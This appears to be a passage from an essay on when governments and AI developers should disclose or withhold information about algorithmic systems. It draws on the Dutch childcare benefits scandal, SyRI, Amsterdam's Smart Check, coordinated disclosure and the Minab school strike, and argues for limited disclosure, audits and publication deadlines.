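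In 2020 the authority concluded that the tax office had processed records of dual nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The office should have deleted them in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). A parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

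By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains government answers to questions from the lower house of parliament. Even when officials were looking for victims, their initial check missed 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognised.

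The totals cover the whole scandal, and Amnesty International does not blame the model for all of it. Even with a transparent and unbiased model, officials could still have ruined a family over a missing signature if the rules required it. Transparency about the model would have exposed its use of nationality, but parents also needed less harsh rules.

### A court rejects a secret fraud system

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered the gaming argument in a case about another Dutch system, SyRI. Government bodies used SyRI to combine records on matters such as work, housing, taxes and benefits, and to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour.

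The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Secrecy was a large part of the reason. The judges could not check how SyRI worked, and the law did not require officials to tell people they had been flagged. Officials had used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, and the judges could not rule out that it discriminated against people who were poor or had migrant backgrounds. The government did not appeal.

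The judgment does not oblige governments to publish every fraud indicator. SyRI was unusually closed, because neither the public, nor the people it flagged, nor the judges could examine the model. A government that let an independent body inspect such a system would have a better case for keeping some details from the public.

### Amsterdam's open welfare model

Amsterdam's city government tried a more open approach with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of real errors. The city described the project in a public register of algorithms. When journalists asked for the documents and code, it complied immediately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. In other investigations, Lighthouse had fought for over a year to get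 such material.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and its model was of a type that people can interpret. Disclosing which facts it used probably gave little help to cheats, because the city has its own records of past benefits and investigators can ask for bank statements to check assets.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then tested it without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it, so non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be flagged for a needless investigation. By another measure, Dutch citizens fared worse, since 40% of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. The city used the first measure because it wanted to spread the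 burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight and others less, until the gap by nationality had nearly disappeared. In 2023 it tested the new version on almost 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city had also tested its human caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing a model.

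| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Human caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Retrained model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Retrained model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The pilot included so few applications that chance may explain part of the reversal. But the model also flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

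The model was understandable, but that did not make its bias obvious. The city's staff found the bias by comparing the model's choices with the results of human checks, and the journalists later confirmed it. Openness seems to have mattered more in deciding what to do about the bias, because an official with a secret model could have continued using it without worrying about criticism. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, said that it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

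Openness did not let the people affected stop the project. A council representing welfare recipients opposed the whole project and persuaded the city to remove some variables, including age, but the city still went ahead with the pilot.

After the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias but, by June 2025, had postponed it several times. If cities have to publish only the mistakes made by algorithms, a city may drop an algorithm and return to people who make just as many. A transparency rule for welfare decisions should therefore require cities to publish the same figures for both.

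### Flaws that attackers could use

Publishing a software flaw informs attackers as well as users. Keeping it secret is also risky, because an attacker may find the flaw independently and a company under no pressure may never fix it. Many researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company privately and publish once a fix is available or a deadline passes. Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline stops the company from keeping the flaw secret to avoid fixing it.

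The WannaCry attack of May 2017 illustrates the danger of waiting too long to disclose a security flaw. The US National Security Agency had known about a flaw in Microsoft Windows, reportedly for more than five years, and had used it for spying instead of telling Microsoft. Hackers then obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April, a month after Microsoft released a fix. In May, WannaCry used the tool to lock computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 34% of National Health Service trusts in England.

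The agency's silence had left everyone exposed to anyone who stole or rediscovered the flaw. But many victims still had not installed a fix that Microsoft had made available to them two months earlier, so users also need time to install a fix before details are published.

AI systems fit this arrangement less well. A company may be unable to fully block a trick that makes its chatbot ignore safety rules, and the same trick may work on rivals' models. A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. And if a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, updating it cannot make a published explanation secret again, so a researcher who published one after 90 days would be reckless.

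In such cases, governments and developers can usually disclose the danger without revealing the method. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, mentions "multiple instances of apparent attempts" to create bioweapons with AI products. A legislator can act on that without knowing what anyone typed. Similarly, a developer could publish how dangerous a model was but show the test questions and answers only to vetted evaluators.

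### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the US military relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify its most important targets and help choose weapons. The *New York Times* reported that US investigators had found the US responsible for the strike, which President Trump had blamed on Iran.

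Nobody disputes that the school was hit, but people still disagree about AI's role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

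Others blame people. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that human reviewers had outdated information, so they had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance for the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* draws on a *Los Angeles Times* report that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school and that there were failures in its target databases.

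Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places the strike in a series that includes a 2015 attack on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

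Even a supplier may not know what its product did. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Most of these accounts could be true together. An old record may have led Maven to recommend the school, and an officer may then have approved the strike without checking further. The recommendation could still have influenced the decision even though an officer approved the strike.

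However, the accounts point to different remedies, so the military may fix the wrong thing until the cause is known. If the main problem was an outdated database, the military needs better records, and perhaps more automation. Some targeting experts think software could compare targets with public maps and flag anything odd. If officers trusted Maven too readily, more automation could make things worse, and they need more time and colleagues to check its recommendations. If the main cause was cuts to the staff who protect civilians, the Pentagon should rehire them.

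People saw the harm and recognised it within hours, but nine months later the public still did not know how far AI had contributed. A harm can be highly visible and publicised without its cause becoming known.

The Pentagon opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, says the military also delayed an intelligence review of the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that in July members of Congress called for the findings to be published. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. By then, a United Nations mission had counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

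The Pentagon has some good reasons for secrecy. If Iran learned which signs Maven uses to identify military sites, it could hide real targets or build convincing decoys. But Iran already knows the building was a school, and it could probably learn little of use from the age of the satellite images, the contents of the target record or what Maven showed the officer who approved the strike. The Pentagon could publish a summary of these facts and give the full record to members of Congress who are cleared to read it.

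### Showing secrets to a few people

Limited disclosure is the usual compromise when publication would be dangerous. A company can send confidential reports to a regulator, as SB 53 requires for certain incidents. These reports cost little to produce, but the company chooses what to include. A company can also give an auditor access to the system to look for anything the company left out or never noticed.

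The journalists who studied Smart Check had partial access. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving them records on individual applicants, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. This let outsiders measure bias without reading anyone's file, but it was slow, and Lighthouse had to trust the city's figures. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. A regulator could avoid many of these problems by sending an auditor to run the tests on the city's computers.

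In September 2026 California created a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that review AI models for safety risks and recommend improvements. The legislation also sets standards of independence and integrity for AI auditors. According to the State of California, officials have until 1 May 2027 to publish the certification criteria, so certified reviews are unlikely to begin before then.

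In his order, Newsom also told officials to study whether large developers should have to host these organisations in their laboratories, which suggests that the September legislation does not already require it. AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators in those laboratories.

A reviewer that finds a serious problem but can only advise the developer cannot stop the danger if the developer ignores the advice. The law should let reviewers tell state authorities about unresolved dangers without breaching confidentiality.

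Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share developers' confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. One reason is that developers often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with weaker safeguards than the public versions have, and outsiders are unlikely to notice problems with those models.

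Sharing increases both the chance that somebody acts and the chance of a leak. Suppose each state that receives a report has an independent 30% chance of acting on a warning in it, and a 2% chance of leaking it. With n states, the chances that at least one acts and at least one leaks are

P(action) = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

P(leak) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

| States that receive the report | At least one acts | At least one leaks |
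|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 5 | 83% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% |

In this example, going from one state to five adds a lot of protection, while going from five to ten adds less and nearly doubles the risk of a leak. The benefit would be smaller if each state assumed another was dealing with the problem. States could share a summary of the danger widely and keep the most sensitive details in New York, so that a leak would do less damage.

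### When the only reader does nothing

Limited disclosure relies on the people who receive the information. A regulator may lack the staff to read it, or may be reluctant to admit that it missed a problem earlier. It may also be captured, meaning it has come to serve the organisations it is supposed to control. Secrecy makes these failures harder to notice, because outsiders cannot see which warnings the regulator ignored.

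The Dutch data protection authority investigated the childcare benefits system only after people outside the government had complained, but it then fined the tax office €2.75 million (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). It later fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over a secret blacklist that included 270,000 people (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). These fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so they may not have deterred much.

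Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) quotes the authority's view that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry. In 2025 the authority examined the tax office's algorithms and found that about half had no proper justification and were discriminatory. Yet in its letter it only questioned whether they complied with privacy law, and the tax office replied that talk of illegality was exaggerated. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, accuses the authority of behaving like the tax office's adviser.

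A second reviewer with different loyalties can help, as state auditors did when they rechecked New York City's enforcement of its hiring law. Courts can do this too, as the EU's highest court required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. For military systems, the second reviewer could be a congressional committee.

Regulators could also publish how many confidential reports they received, how quickly they responded and how often they ordered changes, without revealing any company's secrets. If an agency received 40 reports and ordered no changes, legislators could ask why. The figures would not show whether the agency was right, but someone with access to the reports could then check.

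Legislators could also borrow the deadline from coordinated disclosure. A report would become public after, say, two years unless the agency persuaded a judge that publication would still be dangerous. Instructions for making a weapon would stay secret, but an agency could not keep an embarrassing report secret just by failing to release it.

A second reader of secret material can also be captured by the body under review, and judges often defer to governments on security, so it is safer to keep as little secret as possible. The Dutch tax authorities could have published the share of Dutch and non-Dutch parents whose benefits they stopped, and how many of those parents turned out to have done nothing wrong. Those figures would not have helped anyone commit fraud. Without them, a daycare centre in Almere had to work out the pattern itself.
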